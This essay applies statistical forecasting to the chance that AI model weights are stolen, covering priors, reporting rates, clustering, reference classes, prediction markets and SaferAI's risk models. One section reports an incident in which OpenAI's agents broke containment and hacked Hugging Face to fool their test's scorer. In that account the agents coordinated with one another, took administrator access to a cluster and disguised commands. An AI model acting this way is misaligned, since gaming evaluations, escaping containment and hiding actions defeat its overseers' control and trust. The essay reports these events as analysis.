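*1 − (20 ÷ 25)^0.5 = 0.106, or about 11%*

A flat prior gives every rate the same weight, which means setting α to 1 and β to 0:

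*1 − (20 ÷ 25) = 0.20, or 20%*

*Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) gives the Jeffreys version of this formula. It also warns against estimating a single rate from past data and plugging it into the Poisson model. That method is reliable only when the past exposure is much larger than the future exposure, and here it is only four times as large.

### Why neutral priors disagree

Both priors are meant to be neutral, yet one forecast is almost twice the other. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) compares them with a third, proportional to 1/λ. The third prior doesn't help here because, with no recorded thefts, the formula again gives a chance of zero.

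A forecaster who claims to know nothing about the rate still has to choose one of these three priors, and they differ in how much weight they give to high rates. The flat prior gives rates between 0.1 and 1 theft per lab-year ten times as much weight as rates between 0.01 and 0.1. The Jeffreys prior gives the higher range about three times as much weight, and the 1/λ prior weights the two ranges equally.

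The Jeffreys prior has the strongest case as a default. *Nearly minimax empirical Bayesian prediction of independent Poisson observables* (2023) shows that its expected error, on a standard measure, is never more than 4% above the lowest upper limit that any method can guarantee. But that guarantee covers every possible rate, including absurd ones such as 50 thefts a year at each developer. Someone with good reason to rule out such rates can do better with a different prior.

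The table shows how the two forecasts for the next 5 lab-years change with the record.

| Known thefts | Lab-years observed | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11% | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 28% | 36% |
| 5 | 20 | 71% | 74% |

A longer record without thefts lowers both forecasts, but the flat prior's stays about twice as high. That ratio shrinks only if thefts occur. The gap between 11% and 20% therefore shows how much the forecast depends on the forecaster's assumptions.

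Engineers face the same problem with equipment that has never failed. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses the gamma-Poisson method to estimate how often power sources disconnect from an electricity grid. One power link had 53 recorded disconnections, so its estimate depends almost entirely on the data. Some wind farms had none in four years, so their estimates depend mostly on the prior. The study gives each of six technologies its own prior. A forecast of weight theft also depends mostly on the prior, but there is no obvious group of similar systems on which to base it.

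### An upper bound and near misses

One way to avoid choosing a prior is to calculate an upper bound instead of a forecast. The highest theft rate that would still leave a 5% chance of no thefts in 20 lab-years solves e^(−20λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 3.0 ÷ 20 = 0.15 thefts per lab-year. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: after n observations with no event, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3/n.

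At 0.15 thefts per lab-year, five developers would have an average of 0.75 thefts a year between them, or a 53% chance of at least one. The clean record is compatible with that chance of a theft next year, but also with a chance close to zero, so the 53% should not be quoted as a forecast.

The rule comes from medicine, where researchers use it when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. The same advice applies when there are no recorded thefts of model weights.

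Near misses are more informative than a count of zero incidents, if anyone records them. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, take an example from nuclear safety. The 2011 tsunami struck two power stations at Fukushima, and one of them, Daini, escaped a complete blackout because it happened to keep an external power line. Daini would be a success in a count of accidents, but an analyst studying near misses would estimate how likely the same events were to end in disaster.

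Suppose the five developers had stopped two intruders who were close to copying the weights, and that such attempts succeed one time in four. The forecaster can then estimate the rate of serious attempts from a count of two instead of zero, and take a quarter of it:

*1 − (20 ÷ 21.25)^2.5 = 0.14*

The flat prior gives 17%, so the gap between the priors has shrunk from nine percentage points to three. However, the estimate now depends on a new guess, the one-in-four chance of success. Security staff who have studied the two attempts could at least use evidence to debate that guess, but Wheatley and colleagues find that victims seem to report almost-successful attacks less often than data left exposed by accident.

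### Thefts that occur and thefts that become public

So far the example has assumed that every theft becomes public. Suppose instead that only half do. Known thefts then happen at a rate of λ/2, and the chance of a clean record is e^(−10λ) instead of e^(−20λ). The 20 lab-years are worth only 10, and with the Jeffreys prior the chance that a theft occurs next year rises:

*1 − (10 ÷ 15)^0.5 = 0.18*

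Unlike dividing the count by the reporting rate, shrinking the exposure works even when the count is zero.

The chance that a theft occurs next year and becomes public is a different matter. Only half of next year's thefts will come out, so next year's 5 lab-years shrink to 2.5:

*1 − (10 ÷ 12.5)^0.5 = 0.106*

This is the same 11% as before, because the reporting rate affects the past and the future equally and cancels out.

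| Share of thefts that become public | Chance that a theft occurs | Chance that a theft occurs and becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 2% | 73% | 11% |

A forecaster must therefore know whether the question asks about all thefts or only those publicly confirmed. Most forecasting questions have to be resolved publicly, so their criteria usually require a theft that the victim, a government or a reliable news outlet has confirmed. With a reporting rate of one half, answering 18% to such a question would be too high by more than two thirds. A company deciding how much to spend on security also needs to count unreported thefts, so 11% would be too low for its purposes.

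The cancellation fails if reporting changes. If a new law raises the share of thefts that become public from 50% to 80%, the chance of a public theft next year rises to 15%, even though thieves are no more active. A theft from two years ago could also come to light next year, and whether it counts depends on whether the question is worded as "occurs" or "is disclosed".

The 73% in the last row is unreliable. When only 2% of thefts become public, 20 clean lab-years are equivalent to less than five months of full observation, so the Jeffreys prior, which puts a lot of weight on very high rates, almost entirely determines the forecast. Someone whose prior was equivalent to one theft in 100 lab-years would forecast 4% if all thefts became public and 5% if only 2% did. The default prior can therefore mislead badly about secret theft, and the forecaster has to defend a prior on other grounds.

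### Attacks that come in clusters

Shared suppliers are one reason why attacks often arrive together instead of independently. Another is that a successful method attracts imitators.

To see the effect, take the same five developers but consider intrusions of every kind, and suppose the forecaster expects an average of two a year. A Poisson model gives a chance of at least one of 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. The negative binomial distribution allows for clusters. It has a second setting, the dispersion k, and smaller values of k mean stronger clustering. With a mean of μ, the chance of no event is (k ÷ (k + μ))^k. For a mean of 2 and a dispersion of 0.5:

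*1 − (0.5 ÷ 2.5)^0.5 = 0.55*

The chance of at least one intrusion in a year drops from 86% to 55%, although the average is still two. Years with no intrusions and years with many both become more likely.

| Intrusions in the year | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 45% |
| 1 to 4 | 81% | 41% |
| 5 to 9 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 or more | Under 0.01% | 4% |

Clustering also makes quiet periods less reassuring. If the years are independent, two years in a row without an intrusion would happen 2% of the time in the Poisson model and 20% of the time in the clustered one. Two quiet years would therefore be a good reason to think the average had fallen below two a year under the Poisson model, but not under the clustered one.

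The Poisson model requires the variance of the counts to equal their mean, but real breach counts vary more than that. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) examined four types of American data breach and found a variance much larger than the mean in every one. Clustering could explain this, but so could a rate that drifts over the years. Counts by date of entry could also look clustered if contributors add events to a database in batches. Wheatley and colleagues found bursts of submissions to one database that would fit this pattern.

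Other models describe how clusters form. In a Hawkes process, each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) uses this process and cites earlier work in which such models fitted American breach data better than Poisson models did. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) uses an epidemiological model to follow a single outbreak as it spreads from company to company.

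For a rough application of the Hawkes model, suppose each intrusion leads directly to 0.5 more on average. Each original intrusion then accounts for 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 intrusions, including itself, so an average of two a year means one original a year. If the follow-ups come quickly, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. A forecaster using this model should also raise the estimate straight after an intrusion, then lower it as the weeks pass.

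The gamma-Poisson forecast for thefts is itself a negative binomial, and with the Jeffreys prior and no recorded thefts its dispersion is also 0.5. Its extra spread comes from uncertainty about a rate assumed to be constant and would shrink as thefts accumulated, whereas spread caused by clustering in the attacks would remain however much data there was. Four or five annual counts are far too few to estimate the dispersion for AI developers, so forecasters have to take a value from larger datasets.

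### Rates that change

A long-run average also gives a poor forecast when the rate is changing. Suppose the five developers have 1, 2, 4 and 8 intrusions in successive years. The average is 3.75 a year, but if the doubling continues, there will be 16 the next year, more than four times the average.

Giving recent years more weight only partly accounts for growth. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, the weighted average is 5.7, which is still below last year's 8. Weighting reduces the influence of old data but does not project a trend forward. To do that, the forecaster has to include growth in the model and decide how long it will last.

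Weighting also reduces the amount of evidence. Applied to the theft record, which has no incidents, the same weights cut 20 lab-years to 9.4 and raise the Jeffreys forecast from 11% to 19%. The increase comes entirely from the forecaster's decision to give less weight to older years without thefts.

An assumed trend matters even more. If the theft rate doubles every year, the most recent year's rate was half the coming year's, and the rate the year before that was a quarter. The 20 lab-years without a theft therefore count as 5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) ≈ 4.7 lab-years at the coming year's rate. If the rate halves every year, they count as 150.

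| Trend in the theft rate | Lab-years at next year's rate | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 150 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Steady | 20 | 11% | 20% |
| Doubles every year | 4.7 | 30% | 52% |

A record with no events cannot show which row is right, so forecasters have to estimate the trend from other evidence. Breach data show that rates can change abruptly. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) corrected American breach counts for late reports and found that the frequency was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose, across states and levels of severity. A forecast that assumed the long stable period would continue would have been too low.

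Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, which can break an upward or downward trend. According to the Cyentia Institute, physical theft and tampering have become less common, partly because remote attacks are easier to repeat on many victims and partly because companies now encrypt stored data. Attacks through internet-facing applications ranked sixth among methods of entry over 2014–2023 and second in 2024. Defenders who close one route may push attackers to another, so a fall in one type of intrusion doesn't necessarily mean that total intrusions have fallen.

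Attackers sometimes adapt by becoming harder to detect. The number of publicly recorded incidents levelled off from about 2013, and the Cyentia Institute links this to groups that stayed hidden inside networks instead of taking data and leaving. An analyst at the time could easily have taken the plateau as a sign that security was improving, and a flat record of thefts of model weights could mislead in the same way.

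Wheatley and colleagues suggest monitoring smaller organisations for early warning, since criminals may test new techniques there first. A run of thefts from small AI companies would be a good reason to raise the estimated probability of theft from large ones, even if the large ones had recorded none.

### The reference class problem

All these forecasts use only the developers' record. A forecaster who wants a more informative prior must base it on other organisations' records, and different choices of organisation give different probabilities. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects more than the view of probability as a frequency, because someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case to base it on.

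Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo that many people entered without paying. Of the ten Boy Scouts there, nine paid. Of the three Canadians, two paid. Alfred is both a Boy Scout and a Canadian, so the chance that he sneaked in is 10% based on the Boy Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Narrowing the group to Canadian Boy Scouts doesn't help, because Alfred is the only one.

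A leading AI developer is in much the same position. It is a large firm, a technology firm and a target of state espionage, and very few other organisations are all three. The next table uses each class to make a forecast for the five developers. The starting rates in the first three rows are converted from the Cyentia Institute's annual probabilities for firms with $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue, information firms and the public sector. Nobody publishes a rate for espionage targets, so the table uses the public-sector rate for them. In each case, the share of incidents that would be thefts of weights is a guess, and the table assumes that all thefts become public.

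| Reference class | Incidents per organisation per year | Assumed share that are weight thefts | Forecast from the class alone | Forecast after adding 20 clean lab-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | 0.088 | 1 in 20 | 2% | 2% |
| Large firms | 0.26 | 1 in 20 | 6% | 4% |
| State espionage targets | 0.115 | 1 in 4 | 13% | 6% |
| AI developers | No known thefts | Not needed | No forecast | 11% (Jeffreys prior) |

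Each class has an obvious defect. Technology firms run similar computers, but most are small and hold nothing that a government would want. Large firms supply plenty of data, but mostly about criminals who would not know how to use model weights. The espionage row has the most relevant motive but the weakest numbers. The public sector includes town councils as well as national ministries, and strict disclosure rules inflate its count. Changing the guess of one in four to one in eight would lower the 13% to 7%, and changing it to one in two would raise it to 25%. AI developers match the question best, but that class contains no events.

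The last column uses each class as a weak prior, equivalent to half a theft, and updates it on the developers' clean record. This is the power-grid method with organisations in place of power sources. It is a sensible compromise because the class matters most when the developers' own record is short, and matters less as that record grows. The Jeffreys forecast of 11% is higher than all three informed ones, so a "neutral" prior need not give a cautious or central forecast. Larger guesses for the shares would reverse the comparison.

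### One class or several

The main argument for using a single reference class is that it keeps the forecaster honest. Anyone can check where the number came from, and there are no weights to adjust until the answer looks right. A single class works well when it clearly fits the question. For example, the class of large firms would be a reasonable choice on its own for forecasting whether the five developers will have any publicly recorded incident.

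No reference class fits weight theft very well, which is a reason to use several. If some overestimate the risk and others underestimate it, their average will usually be closer to the truth than a class picked at random. But two of the rows above could easily err in the same direction, because the figures for technology firms and large firms come from one database that under-records quiet thefts. Averaging them counts that weakness twice.

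Averaging is also wrong when the classes describe separate dangers. Suppose the large-firm row measures theft by criminals and the espionage row measures theft by governments. A developer faces both, so the forecaster should add the rates. In thefts per lab-year, before updating on the clean record:

*0.013 + 0.029 = 0.042*

For five developers, this gives a 19% chance of at least one theft. Averaging the two forecasts would give 10%. A forecaster should therefore check whether the classes provide rival estimates of one risk or estimates of different risks before averaging them. For weight theft, the risks are mostly different, so adding the estimates is closer to right.

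A forecaster can also keep one class but allow for uncertainty in its rate. Mengesha and colleagues treat uncertain quantities as log-normal, with a 95% range from the central estimate divided by some factor to the central estimate multiplied by that factor. If the large-firm theft rate of 0.013 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the forecast rises from 6% to about 11%, because a rate ten times higher adds far more risk than a rate ten times lower removes.

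It will take a long time to find out which reference class was right. The technology and espionage rows imply about 0.004 and 0.029 thefts per lab-year, and ten more years without a theft at five developers would favour the lower rate by a factor of only 3.4. Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many forecasts, because the cases on which two models disagree will show that at least one of them is wrong. An insurer with thousands of policies can run that test, but someone forecasting weight theft at five companies has too few cases. That forecaster could instead apply the same rule for choosing classes to hundreds of AI suppliers, or to more common kinds of intrusion, and see how it performs there.

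A forecaster can also decline to give a number. Mengesha and colleagues do this when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. The theft rates considered here range from 0.004 per lab-year, for technology firms, to 1.25, for the Jeffreys prior with 2% of thefts becoming public. A forecaster who finds both credible should therefore not estimate how often thefts occur. They can still forecast whether a theft will become public next year, because the steady-rate forecasts for that range only from 2% to 20%.

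## How forecasters and risk models have handled these events

On 9 May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that a leading AI developer would announce a theft of its model weights before 2027 at 41%. Forecasts that assume a constant rate, based on the developers' record of no such announcements, give at most 20% for a whole year, and less than eight months of 2026 remained.

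The market, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights...*, covers Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By that day the four had gone about 13.4 lab-years since the start of 2023 without a known theft of closed weights, and 2.6 lab-years were left in 2026. The Jeffreys prior gives:

*1 − (13.4 ÷ 16)^0.5 = 0.085, or about 8%*

A price of 41% implies about 0.2 announced thefts per lab-year. If that had been the rate all along, the four developers would have had only a 7% chance of reaching May 2026 without one. The traders may have thought that attackers were improving, which a steady rate doesn't account for. But the market had only 36 traders, and two automated ones that explained their bets in the comments gave much lower estimates, 18% and about 25%. One pointed out that an attacker has to break in and steal the weights in particular, and that the company then has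 to announce it. By early December, none of the four developers had announced a theft.

### Forecasting questions and their resolution criteria

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, 57 forecasters put the chance that the weights of OPT-175B would leak publicly before 2023 at 1% (*Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, 2022). Meta had given the weights of this language model only to approved researchers. The answer was no, but about two months later someone leaked LLaMA, which Meta had shared in much the same way. The "no" therefore did not show that weights shared this way would stay private. It also did not rule out a secret theft of OPT-175B, because the question's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer, required the weights to become publicly available.

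Questions about AI-assisted attacks usually require attribution. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) could resolve yes only if the disaster was widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters on Metaculus gave this a 0.5% chance, and the answer was no. Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property...*, copied from another Metaculus question, had the same condition and the same answer. Thefts of that size surely happened, but none was widely attributed to AI.

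RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and covered infrastructure in 19 countries until 1 July 2026. The criteria for damage and AI involvement were easy to meet. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million was enough damage, and AI-written phishing emails could count as AI involvement. But a government, a large security company or a similar body also had to link the attack to a state before the deadline, so a blackout caused by hackers in June would not have counted if investigators had named the state in August.

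The question's introduction cited a survey in which half of the respondents at infrastructure organisations reported an AI-powered attack in the past year. The question resolved as no, and the 67 forecasters had put the probability at 4% in their final forecast, apparently because they paid more attention to the resolution criteria than to the survey.

| Event | Source | Forecasters | Chance of yes | Outcome | What must become public |
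|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak or hack of OPT-175B before 2023 | Metaculus | 57 | 1% | No | The weights themselves |
| AI cyberattack causes a disaster costing over $1 billion before 2025 | dschwarz and will_aldred | 84 | 0.5% | No | Wide attribution to AI |
| State attack using AI disrupts infrastructure before July 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 67 | 4% | No | Attribution to a state, and the use of AI |
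| Leading developer announces a theft of weights before 2027 | Manifold | 36 | 41% (May 2026) | Open | The developer's announcement |

These three resolved questions are weak evidence that the forecasters were good. Their forecasts implied a 95% chance that all three answers would be no. Giving each event a 10% chance would have implied a 73% chance of the same result, so the result was only 1.3 times as likely under their lower forecasts.

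Three more open questions concern weights:

- Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* is about whether OpenAI's agents took any of the company's weights during the Hugging Face incident. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters gave confirmation a 7% chance. If a real theft had a one-in-three chance of being confirmed by the deadline, that would imply a 21% chance that the agents took weights.
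- Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...* stood at 50% in December 2025, for a theft attributed before 2030. It had three traders, so the price is almost worthless as evidence.
- Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system...* covers weights that anyone steals or leaks from a frontier developer before 2030. Only six people had made a forecast by December 2024.

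The last of these would count a leak by an insider or a customer's employee, as happened to Mistral, but Manifold's market on announcements would not, because it requires a cyberattack. Averaging the two prices would mix different events as well as different deadlines.

### Expert forecasts of reported losses

Forecasting official statistics avoids arguments about whether an event happened. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The last column, added here for comparison, shows what losses would be if they kept growing at their 2022 to 2025 average.

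| Year | Median forecast, slow AI progress | Median forecast, rapid AI progress | Recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The experts' median forecasts imply growth of 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid, so they expect growth to slow even in the rapid case. That may be sensible, because growth of 27% a year rarely lasts long. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion by 2031 under rapid progress, so they didn't rule out the recent trend continuing.

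All these figures cover only the losses that victims report. If the share reported rose from 20% to 30% by 2031, that alone would raise the total by half, about the size of the gap between the two scenarios. The panel also expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to cause much of the increase. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to break-ins at AI developers, which may add little to the FBI's loss figures even when the intruder takes something valuable.

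The panel also considered a much larger event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. Cyberattacks were among the causes forecasters mentioned most often, but none of the known intrusions by AI agents came close to that threshold.

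### Was the July 2026 intrusion foreseeable?

An AI agent can break into a company only if it is capable of doing so, tries to, and has an opportunity. Forecasters have had the most success predicting capability.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders, argues that the agents' hacking ability should not have surprised anyone. Several benchmarks had already shown that the best models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 consistently took over a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take human experts several working days.

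This is a good argument, but Epoch AI made it after the event and doesn't cite anyone who had given a probability beforehand. Its index of hacking ability also showed the newest models far above the earlier trend, so a forecaster who had extended that trend would have underestimated them.

Forecasts had a similar weakness. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks, the best score was 35% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. The forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the other four benchmarks, which tested mathematics and machine-learning research.

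Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of Cybench scores were wrong because some forecasters did not extrapolate from earlier scores and others expected companies to withhold high scores that might make their models look dangerous. Uncertainty about disclosure also affects counts of intrusions.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about a race to build very powerful AI, did better on Cybench. It predicted a score of 80% by December 2025, though under different test rules. It was probably less accurate about agents inside their developers' own systems. For December 2026, it gave the leading company's best model a 1% chance of successfully taking over enough computers to run unmonitored programs. By July, OpenAI's agents had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. That may not meet Dean's exact definition, but it makes 1% look too low.

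Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face case, had come third in the 2025 survey but still began the investigation with several wrong ideas about what the agents had done. Hundreds of agents had worked together, and the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. Cotra had known that several models took part, but had expected a few separate escapes or one agent with some helpers.

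Cotra had also assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but they had already found a way to work those out. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. About 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained commands that the agent had disguised as other commands.

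Benchmarks of hacking skill don't measure how agents will use that skill. The UK AI Security Institute had described one small warning sign, a model that was accidentally given an impossible task and tried to get into the test's own infrastructure. A forecaster could have used that case to predict that agents would sometimes cheat by attacking the systems around them, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would organise.

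Opportunity depends partly on the developer's mistakes, such as leaving a test connected to the internet, and partly on the AI's capability. OpenAI's agents created an opportunity by finding an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, so multiplying separate estimates for capability and opportunity would have understated the risk.

Capability also affects which past runs count as exposure. A million evaluation runs by models that could not hack anything are no evidence about whether capable models will try. A forecaster should therefore count runs only from the point at which benchmarks show that models can carry out the intrusion in question, which makes the record shorter but more relevant.

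### Multiplying the steps of an attack

If there are too few past events for a base rate, analysts can break an attack into parts, estimate each one and multiply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for SaferAI, a nonprofit. Each has the same form:

*annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

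One model covers ransomware attacks by criminal groups of about ten people on companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. In its starting scenario, the criminals get no real help from AI.

| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Estimated step by step |
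| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year make 2,000 in total. If 6.4% succeed, that is 128 successful attacks, and at about $0.8 million each they cost roughly $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Four of the later steps have chances of 65%, 90%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 42%, and the other steps reduce that to 6.4%. An attack can therefore be likely to succeed at most steps and still usually fail.

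Murray and colleagues checked the result against known payments. The model implies that 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people they estimate to be in the trade would collect $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the model's order of magnitude but not any single factor, because an overestimate of one could cancel an underestimate of another.

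The estimate runs from under $2 million a year, with every input in the table at the low end of its range, to $2.4 billion, with every input at the high end. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, so a fairer 90% range treats them as independent and log-normal. The top of that range is about 90 times the bottom, mostly because of uncertainty about the number of groups. The range doesn't include uncertainty about the 6.4%.

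The individual factors also depend on base rates. The team estimated ten groups by multiplying about 700 criminal affiliates by the shares that were the right size, chose such victims and used such methods. The team assumed the first share, one third, and based the others on published figures about past attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that victims often stay silent and can only report attacks they have detected, so breaking a risk into steps does not remove the problem of missing incidents.

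### Adding AI to the model

To estimate how much AI would help the attackers, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts to revise the ransomware model's factors. For each factor, the experts assumed that the criminals had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They made estimates alone, discussed them, and then gave final estimates. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success.

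The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one risk model, so for the other eight the team used a language model playing five invented experts. On the ransomware risk model, where both methods were available, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, and in some cases the human experts' increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

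In the government espionage scenario, which is the closest to a theft of weights, the language model estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the risk by hindering the attackers. The language model lowered several factors only slightly, but multiplying them produced a large drop in the total. Murray and colleagues think the drop is partly an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the original ones and so cut off the high values that raise an average. They advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

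The method is even harder to apply to intrusions by AI agents. It measures AI's effect by multiplying a baseline from a world without AI, and that baseline is zero for these intrusions, so the result is always zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes the related criticism that existing methods for measuring cyber risk were designed with human attackers in mind and do not allow for AI systems that act on their own or for abilities that change quickly.

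### Steps towards a theft of weights

The AI 2027 forecast applies a looser version of this approach to model weights. Dean estimates how large the weights will be, how well companies will protect them and how many employees will be working for an adversary, then writes a scenario that fits those estimates, in which China steals the leading American company's weights in early 2027.

Some of Dean's inputs are also base rates. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access to sensitive information, or five in every 1,000, are compromised at the start. This is roughly the proportion of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. Other inputs have held up well. Dean expected the leading American company to be at level 3 of RAND's security scale in December 2026, and the reviews reported that month placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level.

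Security levels still do not give a probability of theft, because they leave out how often anyone tries. Dean defines a company as secure against a type of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating one serious attempt. Suppose such attackers make ten independent attempts in a year:

*1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40*

The company would meet the definition and still have a 40% chance of losing its weights. With one attempt a year, the chance would be 5%. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to the truth, and the company may not know either.

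Dean also used polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Someone who put the chance at 55% could agree, so the 78% who agreed is not an estimate of the probability. If the chance is just over half, spread evenly over about five years and five developers, the rate is about 0.027 thefts per lab-year. That is close to the 0.029 for the reference class of espionage targets, although the 0.029 depended on a guess about how many intrusions are thefts of weights.

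In a later poll, ten participants gave the US government a 47% chance of discovering such a theft within a month. Dean's scenario assumes that it does. If the government took longer, or kept the discovery secret, a forecasting question about a public announcement could resolve as no in the year of the theft.

Forecasts like these also influence one another. One of Manifold's automated traders cited the scenario's date of early 2027 as a reason to bet against a theft in 2026. A forecaster who averaged the market price with Dean's forecast would count some of the same reasoning twice.

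### Direct estimates or separate steps

Critics of step-by-step models argue that experts would do better to use everything they know to estimate the final outcome directly. Experts could then allow for how attackers and defenders react, which a fixed multiplication can miss. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, for example, the model's estimate of harm doubles. But more profitable attacks may also attract more criminals, and if attempts doubled too, the harm would quadruple. Victims might instead spend more on security and cancel much of the increase.

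The critics' second objection is that a model can miss disagreement among experts. Experts who agree on every step but disagree on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. The model does not capture that disagreement if its designers choose the structure themselves and ask experts only about the steps.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier. When people estimate a total, they may be imagining different attackers and victims without realising it, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know when choosing what to fix. The researchers cite older studies in which breaking estimates down gave better results, but acknowledge that those studies may not apply to cyberattacks.

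The critics have the better case when a forecaster needs one probability, because leaving out a reaction by attackers or defenders can affect the result more than improving the estimate of any single step. But a total probability doesn't much help a security team decide what to fix. SaferAI's researchers would like to collect both direct and modelled estimates for the same attacks and use the direct ones to check the models, but so far they have lacked the money and the experts' time. They also have not yet tested the models against real incidents.
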